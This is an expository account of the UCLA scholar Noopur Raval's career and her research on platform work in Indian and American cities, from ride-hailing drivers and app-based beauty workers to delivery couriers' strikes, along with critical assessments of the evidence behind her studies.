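# Noopur Raval's career and research on platform work and artificial intelligence

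## Education, posts and collaborators from 2010 to 2026

Noopur Raval is an assistant professor of Information Studies at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). She studies platform work, also called gig work, which is paid work assigned through an app that matches workers with customers, such as driving for Uber or its Indian rival Ola. Most of her research on the subject comes from Indian cities, especially Bengaluru (also known as Bangalore). Since 2019 she has also published on artificial intelligence outside the West, including the manual labour involved in building it.

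According to her UCLA faculty page, Noopur Raval completed a BA in 2010 at Christ University in Bangalore, with majors in English literature, media studies and psychology. She then moved to Jawaharlal Nehru University in New Delhi, where she completed an MA in Arts and Aesthetics in 2012 and an M.Phil. in Cinema Studies in 2014. The M.Phil. is a research degree that Indian universities offered between the master's and the doctorate. Ranjani Mazumdar advised Raval's thesis on religion, politics and scandal in new media, titled "Staging the media sensorium".

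### Wikipedia in Indian languages

During the MA, Raval also worked as a program manager for Access to Knowledge in 2011–12, according to her CV of July 2023. The Wikimedia Foundation, the charity behind Wikipedia, ran this programme jointly with the Centre for Internet and Society in Bangalore. She trained and supported volunteer editors in ten Indian-language Wikipedias. The programme grew out of the Foundation's plan to expand in the Global South. The Foundation opened an office in New Delhi in 2011, its first outside the United States, but soon handed the India programme to the Centre and narrowed it to Indian languages.

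In *The Encyclopedia Must Fail!*, Raval (2014) drew on this period to question how Wikipedia was trying to become more diverse. About nine in ten editors were men, and the usual remedy was to recruit more women. Raval agreed that more women should edit, but doubted that recruitment alone would change which facts the encyclopedia accepts or whom it expects to write them. She argued mostly from her own experience as an editor.

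The best-known subject in her essay is the novelist Bama, who writes about women in Tamil Nadu who are Dalits, the people ranked lowest in the Hindu caste order. Raval created a Wikipedia article on Bama in January 2012, and another editor proposed deleting it within minutes. She recalled arguing for two days to save it, and took the episode as a sign of how narrow Wikipedia's idea of a noteworthy person was. A reader named Netha checked the page's history and posted a correction under the essay, pointing out that the complaint had been a lack of citations, that Raval had added one and removed the tag about four minutes later, and that Wikipedia's own pages held no further argument. Raval replied that this was her point, since an unsourced article on Michael Jackson might have escaped the same treatment. That may well be true, but showing it would require comparing how editors treat unsourced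 articles on familiar and unfamiliar people.

Raval worked on India's first collaboration between Wikipedia and a museum, at the National Crafts Museum in New Delhi. The Foundation's guidance for such projects drew on institutions like the Smithsonian and the British Library, and assumed that participants would be trained archivists with their own computers. Raval's group of seven were mostly craft workers and people who managed craft collections. They were fluent in Hindi, and hardly two of them knew how to use a computer. Some staff and volunteers went online only in cyber cafes. They also thought differently about what time outside work was for, so the appeal to give spare hours to a common good made little sense to them. Raval concluded that making a website open doesn't make people equally able to take part in it.

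Raval also worried that rules that look neutral can have uneven results. She and another woman were editing a Wikipedia article about a religious leader arrested on charges of sexually assaulting a minor. The article already described the victim's medical examination, so they wanted to include a medical test of the accused. Three editors outvoted them, citing Wikipedia's policy on living people, and only the details about the victim stayed. Raval had described one of these editors as a man and apologised when Netha pointed out that the editor had never stated a gender, but the uneven result does not depend on the editor's gender.

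In the essay, Raval used "failure" and "queering" as names for a method of staying involved with Wikipedia while continuing to criticize it. She borrowed "failure" from Jack Halberstam's *The Queer Art of Failure*, which treats failure as a way to expose what a mainstream culture takes for granted. Her example was an editing session she designed after the December 2012 gang rape in Delhi. The participants chose articles on court cases that had changed Indian law on sexual violence, and while editing they began to ask whether Wikipedia covered violence against Dalit women at all.

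Several of these interests recur in her research on apps: unpaid time, the user whom designers imagine, the person who doesn't fit, and the position of working within an organisation while criticising it.

### The doctorate at UC Irvine

In 2014 Raval entered the Department of Informatics at the University of California, Irvine. Informatics here means the study of how people and organisations make, use and live with information technology. In a 2022 interview with the Baskin School of Engineering at UC Santa Cruz, she said many such programmes grew out of library science as it moved into digital collections. The informatics courses she assisted on at Irvine covered human factors on the web, video games and society, the social analysis of computerisation, and global disruption and information technology. Much of this overlaps with human-computer interaction (HCI), which studies how people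 use computer systems and how those systems affect them.

As a film scholar, Raval was still an unusual recruit. In her doctoral dissertation, *Platform-Living*, Raval (2020) recalled worrying on the first day that the department had admitted her by accident, without knowing that she could not code. The historian Kavita Philip had played a key part in her discovering the department, and she also credited Lilly Irani and Nishant Shah, whom she had known since her undergraduate years, with pushing her towards it. The work she went on to do needed interviews, observation and history much more than programming, and she thanked the department for never treating a question as out of scope.

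Paul Dourish, a professor of Informatics, supervised Raval's doctorate and chaired her committee. The other members were Philip, whom Raval credited with teaching her historical methods, and Melissa Mazmanian, also of Informatics. Raval and Dourish wrote a 2016 paper on ridesharing drivers, her first on platform work. Her 2020 dissertation examines how apps become part of city life beyond the work itself. It draws on four years of ethnography, in which she spent long periods observing and talking with people in India, Britain and the United States.

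While Raval was an affiliate of the Berkman Klein Center, Harvard's internet research centre, its page *Noopur Raval* described her as collecting oral histories of early South Asian technologists in Silicon Valley, again with Dourish as adviser. Her 2023 CV dates the affiliation to 2016 and lists no publication on that history. She was a Technology, Law and Society Fellow at Irvine in 2017–18. While still a doctoral candidate, she also worked as a research assistant for Fairwork, which rates platforms on how they treat workers, according to Fairwork's *Noopur Raval*. Her CV doesn't list this post.

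### Five internships in industry

Raval spent part of every year from 2015 to 2019 inside a technology company.

| Period | Host | Subject |
| --- | --- | --- |
| June–September 2015 | Xerox Research Center India, Bangalore | How people in India ask questions and look for information in Facebook groups |
| June–November 2016 | Microsoft Research India | Ride-hailing in Bangalore, with and without apps |
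| June–September 2017 | Microsoft India Development Center, Hyderabad | Design research for Project Sangam, a training and job-finding platform for manual workers |
| June–September 2018 | Microsoft Research, Cambridge, UK | How trade, service and gig workers in Britain schedule tasks and keep track of information |
| January–June 2019 | Microsoft Research India | Social hierarchy and algorithms in app-based beauty and wellness work |

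At Xerox her mentor was Preeti Mudliar, with whom she published the results in 2018. The next year she turned to transport under Jacki O'Neill at Microsoft Research. The study in Bangalore covered ride-hailing, which means ordering a car with a driver through an app, and deliberately included older ways of finding a ride. That breadth matters because most work in India is informal, done without a formal contract or social insurance. Drivers there generally did not leave secure jobs to join an app, so researchers who looked only at the app could easily blame it for conditions that existed before it.

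During her 2017 internship, Raval led user research for a Microsoft product. She ran usability tests, interviews and focus groups, and gave the engineers design recommendations. She was helping to build a labour platform, which few academic critics of such platforms have done.

In Cambridge, Raval worked with Sian Lindley in a group that studied the future of work. They wrote a paper on flexibility and productivity in "atypical" work, which was under review when Raval submitted her dissertation. Her CV from three years later does not list it, but one section of the dissertation has nearly the same subject and title. In her last internship, with Joyojeet Pal, she turned to beauty workers and algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, schedule, monitor and rate workers. The internship led to a paper with Pal the same year.

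Raval wrote in her dissertation that internships at Microsoft's laboratories supported a large part of her fieldwork, and she thanked the US National Science Foundation for several grants. A technology company therefore helped fund work critical of technology companies. The conflict of interest is milder than if Uber had paid for the research, because Microsoft did not run the ride-hailing and beauty apps she studied. But Microsoft also had a commercial interest in the subject, as Project Sangam shows.

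A grant of 21,000 US dollars from Azim Premji University in Bangalore let Raval recruit and mentor four graduate researchers for a comparison of app-based taxi driving and food delivery in Mumbai and New Delhi. Late in her fieldwork she had met Simiran Lalvani, Anushree Gupta and Sarah Zia, who were also thinking about platform work in India. She later wrote with Lalvani about the moral side of this work.

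### From AI Now to UCLA

After her doctorate, Raval was a postdoctoral researcher at New York University's AI Now Institute from 2020 to 2022. The institute, founded in 2017, studies the social consequences of artificial intelligence and the power of the companies that develop it, and addresses much of its work to regulators. Raval studied AI systems in the Global South, the history of information systems in formerly colonised countries, and data work. According to New Books Network's *About Noopur Raval*, her profile as a host of academic podcasts, data workers train machine learning models by hand, for instance by labelling the examples from which a model learns. Like the drivers she had studied earlier, data workers do piecework through digital systems, and customers rarely see how much of the service depends on them.

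At AI Now she and Amba Kak also led A New AI Lexicon, a collection of 45 essays. She taught at NYU throughout the period, and her courses included a graduate seminar on critical theories of media and technology and an undergraduate course on technology and ethics. In 2020 she held a fellowship at UC Berkeley's Center for Technology, Society and Policy, and in 2020–21 she had an award as an international collaborator in a Cambridge seminar on the history of AI.

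In July 2022 she moved to UC Santa Cruz for a year to work with Norman Su, an associate professor of computational media and vice chair of the HCI master's programme. She told the Baskin School of Engineering that month that she planned to study employees of large technology companies, chiefly immigrants and people working in the United States on visas. She wanted to learn who was changing the culture of these companies, how they did it and how the changes affected the workers. This focus on employees such as engineers and designers was a clear departure from her earlier research on drivers and data labellers.

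A year later her CV described the project as a study of user-experience (UX) professionals as "change agents" in technology organisations. UX professionals research and design how a product works for its users, a job Raval had done in Hyderabad. The one-line description does not mention the immigrants and visa holders, though she may still have studied them. It is too short to show whether the project narrowed or changed course.

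*Noopur Raval*, a bibliography of computing research that runs to 2025, lists no papers with findings from the project, though such a bibliography can miss journals outside computing. The closest title, on solidarity between academic and technology workers, belongs to a conference event in April 2022, before she arrived in Santa Cruz. UCLA's *Noopur Raval*, a more recent biography, still lists "Big Tech and Change-making" among the topics she studies. For now, the project is best treated as announced research without published results.

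Raval accepted the UCLA post before she started at Santa Cruz and took it up in fall 2023. She described the Department of Information Studies as a fairly traditional library and information science programme with a digital side, which she would join. UCLA appealed to her partly because it is a public university. In the 2022 interview, she said that she had gone through public education herself and had seen the social mobility it allows.

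Her newest paper in the computing bibliography, on unions and labour markets in a city in crisis, appeared at the 2025 CHI conference, the main annual meeting in HCI. For 2025–26 she received a Hellman Fellows Award, which UCLA gives to promising assistant professors to support their research and help them towards tenure. Her faculty page lists the award but no project title.

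## Interview and survey studies of drivers and beauty workers

### Ride-hailing drivers in the United States

In *Standing Out from the Crowd* (2016), Raval and Dourish aimed to describe the unpaid parts of a ride-hailing driver's job, such as being friendly to passengers, and how star ratings pressure drivers into doing them. Raval interviewed 18 drivers from across the United States, surveyed 121, and followed several Facebook groups where drivers swap advice and complaints. All 18 interviewees had driven for Uber, and most had also driven for Lyft or another company.

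The paper's title names three kinds of labour. Emotional labour means managing one's feelings and manner as part of a job, as an airline attendant does by keeping up a smile. Body labour covers what drivers do with their bodies and the situations they put them in, such as sitting a few feet from a stranger who may be drunk. Temporal labour is the effort of fitting one's hours to other people's. Raval and Dourish drew on Sarah Sharma's research for this idea. She studied taxi drivers who chose when to work but spent their shifts waiting and hurrying on their passengers' schedules.

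The drivers' accounts of many separate trips can be combined into a single ride. Temporal labour begins before that ride is requested, when drivers decide which hours to work. Driving at night pays much better than driving by day, and one father went full-time with Uber because he could work while his children slept and watch their soccer matches in the afternoon. One woman drove only during the day, despite the lower pay. The best-paid hours also carry the most physical risk, and another driver had narrowly escaped an assault at 2 a.m.

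When a request arrives, the driver often doesn't know the destination, and the drive to the pickup may be longer than the ride itself. Two interviewees phoned passengers immediately to find out whether a trip was worth making.

Most of the emotional labour began when the passenger got in. Drivers offered water and mints, played the passenger's music and put up with rudeness and racial slurs. They avoided discussing films and sports teams to prevent disagreements. When a new driver complained of low ratings despite offering mints, a more experienced one replied that constant cheerfulness looks fake. Choosing a route also required tact. One driver asked passengers which way they preferred even when the driver knew a shorter one, while a professional trainer advised drivers to look sure of the way without questioning anybody.

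Some passengers make illegal requests, such as squeezing more people into the back seat than the law allows or bringing open beer into the car. Drivers risk a bad rating if they refuse and a fine if they agree.

At the end of a ride, the passenger gives the driver up to five stars. Uber warned drivers whose average fell below 4.6 and deactivated their accounts if they did not improve in time; Lyft's threshold was 4.79. If every passenger gives either four or five stars, a driver needs fives from 60% of them to stay at Uber's threshold and from 79% to stay at Lyft's. A driver who received only fours would lose the job, though passengers used to restaurant reviews may think of four stars as praise. Drivers couldn't see who had given them low ratings or why. One driver suggested asking passengers only whether they would ride with the same driver again.

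Ratings explain the emotional labour well. They also explain some of the body labour, including the risks drivers accept to avoid a bad score, but less of the temporal labour, much of which comes from paying drivers by the minute and mile. When a passenger vomited in one driver's car, the driver got a refund for the cleaning, but it did not make up for the hours lost on a weekend night.

The survey was also about ratings. Raval adapted its seven questions from a US Federal Trade Commission workshop on ridesharing. Of the respondents, 47.1% gave the rating system the lowest of five marks and 18.5% the second lowest, though the paper later gives these figures as 45% and 18%. Unhappy drivers are probably overrepresented, because Raval found drivers through their social media groups, and one of the groups she followed was called "Uber Disgruntled Rideshare Drivers".

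Raval and Dourish interpreted these findings using feminist political economy, which counts housework, care and other unpaid work as part of the economy. They called the sharing economy the field's "evil twin". Feminist scholars wanted people to recognise the value of help between friends and relatives, while sharing-economy companies sell something that resembles such help, like a friendly lift or a spare room, and treat the friendliness as included in the price. Uber's app did not allow tipping at the time, so drivers earned nothing extra for being warm, though they could lose their accounts if they weren't warm enough.

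Raval and Dourish acknowledged, citing research from 1959, that taxi drivers had to please their customers long before apps, but argued that ratings raise the stakes. That is plausible, but they interviewed only app drivers, so their comparison with taxis relies on older studies by other people. Not all drivers wanted the protections of ordinary employment. When a lawyer sued Uber for treating drivers as independent contractors, more than ten members of one Facebook group denounced the case because they feared fixed schedules and having to give up their day jobs.

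### Non-standard work in Britain

The 2018 study that Raval carried out with Sian Lindley during her Cambridge internship was also about flexible hours. Raval and Lindley wanted to know how people in non-standard jobs plan their tasks and time. They studied about 20 such workers in Cambridge and London. As in Raval's earlier study of ride-hailing in Bangalore, only some of them found work through apps.

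Their paper on the study was apparently never published, so the closest to a full account is the chapter on time in Raval's dissertation. She and Lindley did publish an extended abstract, *The Future of Work*, with three other researchers for the 2019 CHI conference.

### Becoming a "professional" in Indian beauty work

In 2019 Raval turned from a trade dominated by men to beauty work, which is done mostly by women. Several Indian apps send beauticians and massage therapists to customers' homes and advertise them as trained professionals. In *Making a “Pro”*, Raval and Pal (2019) examined how this label affects work that had been largely informal. They interviewed about 25 women beauticians in Bengaluru, along with company staff, trainers and customers, and observed training.

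Most of the women's gains are clearest when app work is compared with salon work. *Infusing Care in the Gig Economy*, Raval's essay for designers on the same research, quotes a former salon worker who had brought in 100,000 to 150,000 rupees of business a month and received 25,000. Some salons paid irregularly, and workers could be there until ten at night. On the app, the women could decide how many jobs to take. One former parlour owner with two children switched it off whenever her in-laws visited, most of whom did not know that she still worked. She earned less than before but found the arrangement convenient.

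Workers could also return easily. At least four women had left without notice, come back after more than a month, retrained and resumed earning with no obvious penalty. Migrants and single mothers could find work without knowing anyone in the trade because the companies were recruiting in a hurry, though this advantage might disappear once recruitment slowed.

The professional label also changed how strangers treated the women. A masseuse told the researchers that security guards, auto-rickshaw drivers and other men used to proposition her on her way to and from work. After she joined the platform, she would mention the app's name, and people treated her almost as a company employee. Her protection came from the app's well-known brand, so a large salon chain might have protected her just as well.

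In return, the companies expected the women to change how they behaved. Dhull, in *Gender Perspectives on the Digital Economy*, cites Raval and Pal's finding that training taught workers to adapt their outlook to middle-class customers and understand what those customers aspired to. Raval and Pal described the aim as creating "entrepreneurial subjects", meaning people who treat themselves as small businesses and keep investing in their manner and reputation. The American drivers did the same kind of emotional labour, but here the companies taught it in a classroom. The training also conflicts with class and caste hierarchies, since a customer may see a beautician as a servant even though she has been trained to present herself as an expert.

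Raval concluded in the essay that platform work is "not absolutely exploitative or empowering". The essay mainly discusses the benefits, while the academic paper focuses more on tensions with gender, class and caste.

### Later studies of the same trade

Pal returned to beauty work in *Watched, but Moving* (Anwar, Pal and Hui, 2020), which is based on interviews with 19 women from two home-service apps in Bengaluru about how the companies controlled them. Raval and Pal had described the platform as the "anti salon", and Anwar, Pal and Hui agreed that women preferred apps to their earlier workplaces. Several women thought ratings were fairer than a salon manager who had favourites. One woman was accused of stealing perfume, and the company blocked her account for eight days before clearing her. She was grateful, because she thought a salon would have fired her immediately.

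The women found a use for the app's surveillance. When they arrived at a job, they had to send a selfie and enter a one-time code, and the app tracked their location. One woman described these checks to her frightened family as security. Her family dropped their objections after she began earning well, and later stopped phoning to ask where she was in the evening.

Anwar and colleagues were much harsher about flexibility. One of the two apps required at least 30 jobs a month and removed women who fell short, sometimes without warning. It fined them about ten rupees for every ten minutes they were late. Those who completed more than 60 jobs with a rating of at least 4.8 gained "Gold Status", which allowed up to 40 helpline calls a month instead of eight to ten. These findings are hard to reconcile with Raval's essay, in which workers came and went easily. The difference may be partly due to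 timing, as a young mother recalled that she used to work as much as she liked before the company set a minimum.

The workers' professional image also helped them less inside customers' homes than on the street. Customers expected them to sit on the floor or bring their own stools, and not to use the bathroom. Some called them dirty, an insult long tied to caste, or told them to sweep the whole flat. In a salon, managers and other customers had kept such behaviour in check. The women could still cite company policy to refuse a discount or turn away a man who had booked a service meant for women, which gave them more power to say no than they had on their own.

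How workers feel about serving customers at home also depends on the status they started with. In *Men in beauty work and feminization of digital labor platforms*, Komarraju, Pathak-Shelat and colleagues (2025) studied barbers from the Nai caste, a marginalised group whose men have traditionally done this work. The barbers found it humiliating to work in customers' homes, whereas the same kind of app work had raised the status of some of the women in Bengaluru.

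For *Gig Platforms as Faux Infrastructure* (2022), Anwar, Thomas and colleagues interviewed 21 women beauty workers and one independent salon owner by phone. During the pandemic, one app offered the workers it called partners Covid insurance and an interest-free loan of 5,000 rupees. Many of the women were thankful because banks and insurers had never served them. But the loan form was in English and had to be submitted through the app, so some who badly needed the money never applied. The company deducted repayments from borrowers' earnings. One woman said she had received 70 rupees from a 1,600-rupee job after the company took its repayment and fees.

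Another woman broke a tooth in a scooter accident on the way to a customer. She and her husband could not manage to upload the documents needed to claim the accident insurance, and the company had restricted the helpline to jobs in progress. She went back to work ten days later wearing a mask. The researchers call this pattern "faux infrastructure", in which a private system promises people something essential but leaves them to do the work of getting it. They acknowledged that their own views might bias the analysis towards the workers.

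In 2021, women working for Urban Company, India's dominant app for personal services, held a sit-in outside its head office near Delhi after months of internal negotiation. According to Furtado (2022), they wanted lower commissions, an end to arbitrary penalties, control over their working time and a proper way to raise grievances. Dhar and Thuppilikkat (2022) studied the Delhi strike in *Gendered labour's positions of vulnerabilities in digital labour platforms*, and blamed a "false promise of flexibility", the insecurity of being managed by algorithms, poor safety and the women's heavy dependence on the platform. The strikers organised through phones and family networks, with support from an established trade union, and had limited success.

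"False promise" is a much harsher verdict than Raval's. Some of the difference comes from whom the researchers studied, since people on strike are more likely to have grievances than beauticians at large. But the company has since made the harsher verdict easier to defend. Raval reported in 2019 that choosing one's jobs was among the main attractions of the work. CASTAC's *Gender Dimensions of Platform Work* (2026) describes Urban Company's later introduction of "auto-assign", in which workers mark the hours when they are free and the software gives them jobs. Hundreds of women protested in Hyderabad in January 2024. Workers may formally decline a job, but The News Minute's *Pay to join, pay to work* reports that they said they felt pressed to accept whatever the distance or pay.

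Beauty workers also find it harder to organise than drivers do. CASTAC points out that drivers and couriers meet in car parks and outside restaurants, while beauticians spend the day in separate private homes. Unions have scheduled meetings without asking the women, choosing evenings when they had housework, and then judged them uncommitted for not attending.

### What a few dozen interviews can support

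The three Bengaluru studies overlap in authors and participants, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three unconnected teams would be. Pal co-wrote the first two, Anwar and Hui co-wrote the second and third, and nine of the women interviewed during the pandemic had already taken part in 2020.

Interviews are still the best way to learn some things. A single clear account is enough to establish that a practice exists and what it means to the person doing it. For example, one beautician began waiting until each client was seated and watching before she put on a new mask, because a customer had wrongly reported her for not changing it. Company records would not show that she did this for her score.

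Four women in Raval and Pal's study returned easily after a long break, but this does not show how common such returns were or how many other women tried and failed. The 2020 study's researchers found participants by booking treatments through the apps, so the sample excluded women whom the companies had removed. Seventeen of the 19 participants chose to give the treatment during the interview, with the researcher as a paying customer, which may have made some of them careful about criticising the company. Anwar and colleagues cautioned against generalising from their sample.

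The effect on income is even harder to determine. Raval's former parlour owner earned less through the app than she had before, while a woman interviewed during the pandemic said she had earned more than in a salon. Both accounts may be accurate, but estimating the typical effect would require comparing the earnings of similar women on and off the apps, after subtracting commission, travel costs and the cost of products that the companies make them buy.

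## Long fieldwork on platform work in Indian cities

### How Raval did the fieldwork

Raval's dissertation, *Platform-Living*, includes her interviews with American drivers, British non-standard workers and Indian beauticians, but most of her fieldwork took place in Bengaluru. She worked in periods of four to six months between 2015 and 2020. By the end, she had interviewed more than 100 platform workers in at least five cities and spent over 700 hours observing in places such as parking lots, homes, warehouses and training centres. Many of her conversations were "go-alongs", in which a researcher travels with people and talks to them on the way, and she ordered hundreds of taxi and auto-rickshaw rides through apps.

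The five cities are not all Indian, and Raval does not say how many interviews she did in each. If the total includes her earlier studies, which had more than 60 participants between them, she may have interviewed only a few dozen Indian drivers and couriers. She learned as much about them from spending time with them as from formal interviews. In 2016, for example, she could not work out where Bengaluru's drivers took their breaks, so she began taking hour-long rides to the technology districts in the east of the city. One driver told her he would wait under a flyover after dropping her off, because going back to the centre at that hour meant driving without a passenger. After that she knew where to find drivers with time to talk.

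Raval writes that her internships paid for most of this fieldwork, and that she sometimes introduced herself as a graduate student and at other times pursued the same questions as an intern who had to give a company usable design advice. In 2019, a start-up that wanted to sell insurance and other financial products to gig workers also approached her about becoming a research consultant. She acknowledges that ideas about the "right direction" in which to push platforms differed across these settings.

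The industry work gave her access to managers, and it may have made her too ready to accept their account. She concluded that a beauty app set time limits for its treatments to protect workers' time. But the manager she quotes told her that the limits were more for clients, and that they helped the company answer workers who said they couldn't finish three jobs a day. His explanation is at least as consistent with the limits being a way to speed workers up.

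The start-up, however, made her more sceptical. Its founders thought gig workers needed to learn better financial habits. When Raval asked a Muslim auto-rickshaw driver their questions about saving and investing, he said his faith forbade him to profit from money he had not worked for.

### The argument about precarity

Precarity means insecure work and income. The economist Guy Standing argued that insecure workers were becoming a separate class, the "precariat", and many researchers have since applied the idea to people who work through apps. In their view, platforms replace steady jobs with piecework and leave workers to bear the risk. They usually propose making the companies treat workers as employees, as a 2019 California law tried to do.

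Raval objects that this story takes the secure full-time job as its starting point. Such jobs were common in rich countries for a few decades after the Second World War, but formal employment has only ever covered a small part of India's economy. It makes more sense there to compare platform work with the other work a person could get, and Raval argues that by this comparison it looks like a usable stopgap for some people.

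Her main example is Narasimha, an Ola driver from a farming family in Tumkur. Repeated droughts had made the farm unreliable. His parents had expected him to inherit it, so they had never pushed him towards higher education. He saw little point in going back to study when so many graduates were out of work. In 2014 the family sent him to Bengaluru to support them and pay for his younger siblings' schooling. He shared a room with two other migrants and found work on a construction site, where he drove executives, moved the diggers and sometimes washed the car. When a project ended, he had to look for the next one.

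The construction work paid more than Ola and provided a fixed income for as long as a project lasted. Narasimha switched anyway, because he was tired of the dust and of waiting on duty late into the night, and because on the app he had no direct boss. He did not want to be anyone's "servant". When Raval asked whether he felt exploited, he said the earnings could be better, but he was not trying to build a future in Bengaluru. He wanted to earn enough to restore the farm and go home.

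Raval calls plans like this "circuitous investments", in which people accept hard work in one place to pay for a life somewhere else. Narasimha's choice would look like a mistake if you considered only his income. But his plan depends on being able to stop when he has earned enough, and many drivers could not. Taxi drivers in Bengaluru typically worked 10 to 12 hours a day, six days a week, and needed the companies' bonuses to make a decent profit. When Raval returned in 2019, the bonuses had shrunk, and many drivers who had borrowed to buy cars could not afford to quit, so the work was no longer temporary for them.

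A driver named Mahesh told Raval that he and his colleagues read the news about Uber's and Ola's losses and had always known the good money would not last. He had cleaned cars before he became a driver and expected to find other work afterwards.

Later research in the same city supports both parts of this account. For *Platform work in Bengaluru*, Surie (2025) interviewed drivers, electricians, plumbers and carpenters, surveyed workers, and studied how companies design the work. She found that platforms offered openings to educated people whose schooling had not led to good jobs, but also exposed workers to volatile incomes and changing rules, even after they had invested in the job. Surie shares Raval's complaint about theories imported from the global North, and Raval thanks her in the dissertation, so she was not a sceptic testing Raval's account. Her study is still separate evidence,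 and it gives the volatility more weight.

### Platform-living

Raval uses the term "platform-living" to describe how apps become part of daily life, the city and people's sense of right and wrong, as well as their work. Raval argues that researchers who treat platforms only as markets miss how family ties, roads, weather and local politics shape what an app does in a particular place.

Bengaluru's airport lies about 40 kilometres from the city, and the villages in between have almost no app customers. Drivers sent there faced a long wait or an empty trip back, while their daily trip targets stayed the same. Some therefore carried two or three phones, gathered in the empty stretch and booked rides from one another, sometimes using the trips to go to lunch or run errands. It is hard to tell how common this was, because Raval writes in one chapter that many drivers reported doing it with relatives,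 and in another that every driver she asked about such tricks denied using them.

Raval also concluded that flexible hours are a requirement for people whose care duties rule out fixed ones, and that companies will make room for those duties when they need the workers. One morning she was at a beauty platform's training centre while an intern phoned recruits who had missed their eight o'clock final test. Many women in the trade were single mothers or main earners who still ran the household, and the intern told her that the company would have to accommodate them if it wanted to succeed.

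Critics reply that such freedom is worth little if a decent income takes very long hours. Alex Wood and colleagues, whom Raval discusses, described a Kenyan online worker who earned $3.50 an hour and worked 78 hours a week. Raval's material partly supports the critics. A masseuse told her that work on a one-hour booking began at least an hour before the massage, when she phoned the client and started looking for an auto-rickshaw driver willing to carry her folding bed. The app counted only the massage, and the company could fine her for arriving late.

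Drivers kept their own records of their earnings. At the end of a trip with Raval, a Bengaluru Uber driver, Mr Jagdheesh, wrote down the fare in a notebook for his "own record", although the app already showed his earnings. Raval then noticed similar notebooks in almost every car. She calls the practice *hisaab kitaab*, after the traditional account book that a shopkeeper and a customer can both read. Drivers often split the app's totals into cash and digital payments, which helped them work out how much money they would have for the household that week.

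Raval sees the notebooks as a way to contest the companies' version of drivers' earnings. Her examples show household budgeting more clearly than a challenge to the company, since she does not describe a driver using a notebook to win a dispute. American drivers' online discussions support her argument better. When one driver boasted of making $1,865 in a week, others asked about his hours and recalculated his earnings after fuel, maintenance and tax. In one such thread, the driver turned out to be working 80 hours a week.

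### The 2019 study in Mumbai and Delhi

In 2019 Raval used the Azim Premji University grant to extend the research beyond Bengaluru. The Centre for Internet and Society hosted the project, which had four research fellows. In Mumbai, Simiran Lalvani studied food delivery and Anushree Gupta studied ride-hailing. Rajendra Jadhav and Sarah Zia studied the same two trades in and around Delhi. Raval supervised them, helped write the interview questions and continued her own interviews in Bengaluru.

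The team described its methods in *“India's Gig-work Economy” Roundtable*, a recorded discussion from the same year. Lalvani did not want couriers to meet her first as a customer, so she left comments under YouTube videos about strikes and protests. Jadhav ordered food, talked to the couriers who brought it and recruited 15 of them. Couriers who watch videos about strikes may well be angrier than those who happen to deliver a researcher's order. A difference between the Mumbai and Delhi couriers could therefore come from how they were recruited as easily as from the city.

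In Mumbai, Lalvani found that young men often entered food delivery through a *bhai*, or elder brother, an experienced courier from their own neighbourhood. He taught them the job and vouched for them if they lacked paperwork or had an accident. He also monitored their conduct because it reflected on the community. Raval and Lalvani contrasted the apps, which took people of any caste or religion, with Mumbai's traditional lunch carriers, the *dabbawalas*, who recruit largely by caste.

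But Lalvani said at the roundtable that men who delivered for the city's older restaurants had trouble joining the apps because they could not prove they lived in Mumbai. Their employers also gave them meals and somewhere to sleep, which the apps did not. This complicates Raval's comparison, because couriers who moved from informal work to an app sometimes lost protections.

Jadhav found that Delhi couriers rode on pavements and jumped red lights because they were under pressure to deliver on time. A courier in Bengaluru told Raval that many other people broke the same rules, but the company T-shirt made him an easy target for the police.

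### The silent strike

While the team was in the field, a food delivery company switched its couriers in Noida, a satellite city of Delhi, from a flat fee for each order to payment by distance. The company wanted couriers to travel to new residential areas, but for them the change meant fewer orders, more fuel and more risk on the road. Their area manager told them that the decision had come from above and that they could leave if they didn't like it.

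The couriers agreed to log off together and wait. Most were young migrants from Uttar Pradesh and Bihar who had no contacts among local politicians, union leaders or the police. The company never negotiated. It sent text messages threatening to suspend the couriers' accounts, then told them they would lose their deposits unless they replied "y" to say they meant to return. After two weeks almost all of them had logged back in, and the new pay system stayed.

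Raval presents the silent strike as one of many forms of resistance that researchers overlook when they look only for unions and marches. The strike clearly failed, and her account suggests that this was because the freedom to come and go, which workers valued, made a strike look much like ordinary absence. Managers were so used to couriers disappearing and coming back that they did not punish anyone who had taken part.

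Bengaluru's taxi drivers had more leverage because of their political connections. Tanveer Pasha, who led an association of Ola and Uber drivers, won meetings with the leader of a state party that saw the drivers as potential voters. Raval concludes that platform workers' power depends heavily on local politics, including caste, language and religion, and does not follow automatically from sharing the same job. She returned to organised labour in her 2025 CHI paper on unions, written with Thuppilikkat, Dhar and Chandra.

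### Customers' appeals to kindness

In December 2018 a customer filmed a Zomato courier eating from what looked like her order. The video spread, and within a day Zomato had identified and suspended him. Opinion then shifted in his favor, as people asked whether the food might have been his own, pointed out how little time couriers had to eat, and urged customers to offer them water and snacks.

Most of the couriers Raval asked as they waited outside a Bengaluru restaurant said he had been wrong to eat the food, but one, who sometimes made more than 30 deliveries on a hot day, thought an apology and a warning would have been enough. Customers who knew that the companies treated workers badly often responded by tipping. In a short survey by Raval and her colleagues, most customers said they tipped regularly, usually whatever change they were owed.

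She argues that such gestures set a standard of decent treatment and also keep the service comfortable for customers. The second effect seems at least as important, because a customer who rounds up the fare can feel that they have dealt with the problem even though the company's pay rates haven't changed. She and Lalvani published an article on this moral side of the work in 2022.

### Does the argument weaken the case for regulation?

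If insecurity is normal in India, a company could defend almost any terms by comparing them with those of construction workers. Critics of platforms can accept everything Raval says about Narasimha and still argue that platform work may be a bad deal, even if it is better than the alternatives. They can add that apps should be easier to regulate than most informal work. A state that wants to protect day labourers has to find thousands of small employers who keep few records. Uber and Ola are large companies that record every trip and payment.

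Some of Raval's findings support the critics. Most of the Bengaluru workers she and her colleagues asked could not find the contracts they had supposedly signed. Couriers had joined by clicking "I agree", much as they would for a game, and the terms were in legal language that most were not equipped to understand.

In reply, Raval does not deny that the work is insecure, and she accepts that economic criticism of platforms is useful for urgent policy questions. But she objects to treating full-time employment as the only measure of a good outcome. Workers who had left formal jobs in shops and customer service told her that any private employer would exploit them, and they hoped instead for a government post or a business of their own. She also writes that the companies could insure workers and share profits more fairly. She criticises research praising Uber for turning Indian migrants into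 small-business owners, because its only measure of the work is still whether people get richer.

This is a good answer to people who want every driver to become a full-time employee, but a weaker one to demands for accident insurance, a minimum rate of pay or a fair hearing before a company closes an account, because none of those requires a standard job. Raval says little about which of them she would support, since she did not set out to offer solutions. But she did do some practical work on standards. According to Fairwork's profile of her, she did research to adapt its platform-rating principles to Indian conditions.

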